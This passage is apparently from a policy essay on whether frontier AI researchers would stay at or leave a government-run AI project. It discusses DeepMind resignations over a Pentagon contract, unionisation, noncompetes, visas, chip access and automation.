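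Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, combining sick leave with holiday.

That makes four publicly reported resignations at Google, or one for every 250 signatures on the staff letter. The real number is higher, because the BBC also spoke to others who were leaving, according to its report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). But ordinary turnover is far larger. If 200 people were 5 percent of DeepMind in 2024, it had about 4,000 employees. At the 11 percent annual turnover implied by SignalFire's figures, about 440 of them would leave each year for all reasons.

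DeepMind's London staff also tried to change the company from inside. In May they began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise* (Stan, 2026) reported that 98 percent of those who voted chose to join two existing unions. The possibility of a long noncompete may have made staying and organizing more attractive, though Britain's stronger tradition of unions could also explain the campaign.

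### Where people who leave could go

The ban would have its greatest effect if the government took over one laboratory and left the others alone. Staff could join a competitor the following week, and competitors would know whom to recruit. jhallard's scenario assumes this arrangement.

How much departures would hurt the project depends on what its researchers know. Some researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If they are right, even a junior researcher who left could help a rival a great deal, although the project would still have the idea. jhallard puts more weight on tacit knowledge. If that matters more, the project loses something it needs when a researcher leaves, but the rival may not gain much, as Meta found after its hiring spree. A government that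 mainly fears leaks therefore has to worry about more departures than one that mainly fears falling behind.

If the government merged all the American laboratories, the ban would still void a researcher's noncompete, but she would have no established American competitor to join. She could start a company, but it would need chips. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to leave too few chips for anyone outside the project to train a frontier model, while noting doubts about whether this would work. The merged project could also pay researchers less, because nobody would be competing to hire them.

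She could go abroad, perhaps to Mistral in France, but moving a whole laboratory would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could use existing export controls to stop a company from taking its chips abroad. Venture capital is also scarcer there. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy pointed out that American venture capital investment reached $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. A merger would therefore weaken most people's threat to leave, but not that of researchers rich enough to retire.

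A voluntary project, which would compete with private laboratories for staff, could benefit from the ban because it could hire from any laboratory in San Francisco without waiting for a noncompete to expire. To keep those people, it would have to offer better work or better pay. Lockwood ridicules the idea that it could find "more affordable mission-driven staff" in a field where companies pay so much.

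But pay would be a small part of the project's cost. A thousand researchers at $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year. Harris and Harris expected the largest technology companies to spend 200 times as much, $300 billion, on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Persuading Congress to pay government scientists more than the President earns might be harder. The project also could not offer shares in a company that might go public. Harris and Harris suggest letting private investors earn money from any models that are safe to sell, and the project could give its staff part of that income.

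### Secrecy, visas and automation

Secrecy would make people who leave less able to embarrass the project, as well as less useful to a competitor. DeepMind's contracts already forbid staff to criticise Google, even after they leave. Google says it does not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and has dropped it from new contracts, but it has left the old ones unchanged, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Liguori spoke out anyway, but a researcher who revealed secrets when criticising a classified project would risk far more.

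Visas give the government more direct power. An H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, covers only the employer that applied for it. The holder can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own application, but someone on an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, normally has to wait for approval. A worker on either visa who resigns without another sponsor generally has up to 60 days to find one, change immigration status or leave the country. Officials could approve transfers to the project quickly and transfers to its rivals slowly, which would delay researchers much as a noncompete would, despite California's ban. jhallard mentions this kind of favouritism as one of the few ways a government could steer talent.

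This power is limited. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, but many of them must be citizens or permanent residents by now, and so free to change jobs. Those who still need visas would also be the hardest to clear for work on the project. Pressure on them might keep some in their jobs, but it could also send others home or to a foreign laboratory.

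The growing use of AI in research may matter more than either. In February 2025 insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code, and as of December 2026 it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. jhallard argues that a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers will break under pressure, while one with 15 executives and largely automated research would resemble an ordinary defence contractor. If so, the government could wait until staff had lost most of their power, then take control without a mass departure.

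As automation reduces the number of essential staff at a laboratory, each remaining expert could become more important. Losing five people would remove 2.5 percent of an essential staff of 200, but 10 percent of a staff of 50. Automation could also help people who leave, because they could build a competitor with fewer colleagues. They would still need enormous computing power, so access to chips would matter more to them than the freedom to resign, and the government can restrict chips more easily than people.

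### Why most might stay

The best evidence that most researchers would stay is what happened at Google in 2026. Many there objected to its Pentagon contract, but few are known to have left over it, even though those in California could have joined Anthropic without waiting out a noncompete. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated staff might leave, but that younger people were ready to replace them.

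A national project would also appeal to some researchers. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would put up with remote sites and surveillance because they see their work as "a calling rather than a job" and would hate to be left behind. Their argument would be strongest if the project had most of the country's chips and began during an international crisis. Many researchers also want the government to play a larger part. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta asked it to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. More people signed this request than either of the year's protest letters about military work, although asking for such measures is very different from agreeing to work for the state.

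A military contract is also a much smaller change than a takeover. Google's researchers kept their employer, their stock and, in most cases, the same daily work. A project that moved them to a guarded site in the Midwest and bought out their shares would give them more reason to quit and the money to do so.

The departures were also skewed toward people worried about safety. jhallard predicted that safety researchers would go first, and Turner, who left, was one. Kirsch gave Google's poor oversight of its military work as a reason for leaving, and doubted that the company could develop superintelligence safely. A project could keep 95 percent of its staff and still lose most of those who would have warned it about a dangerous model. A board that could block decisions and a protected way to dissent, which Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for reasons other than retention, might do more than a bonus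 to keep such people. Turner and Kirsch had complained that Google could not veto how the Pentagon used its models.
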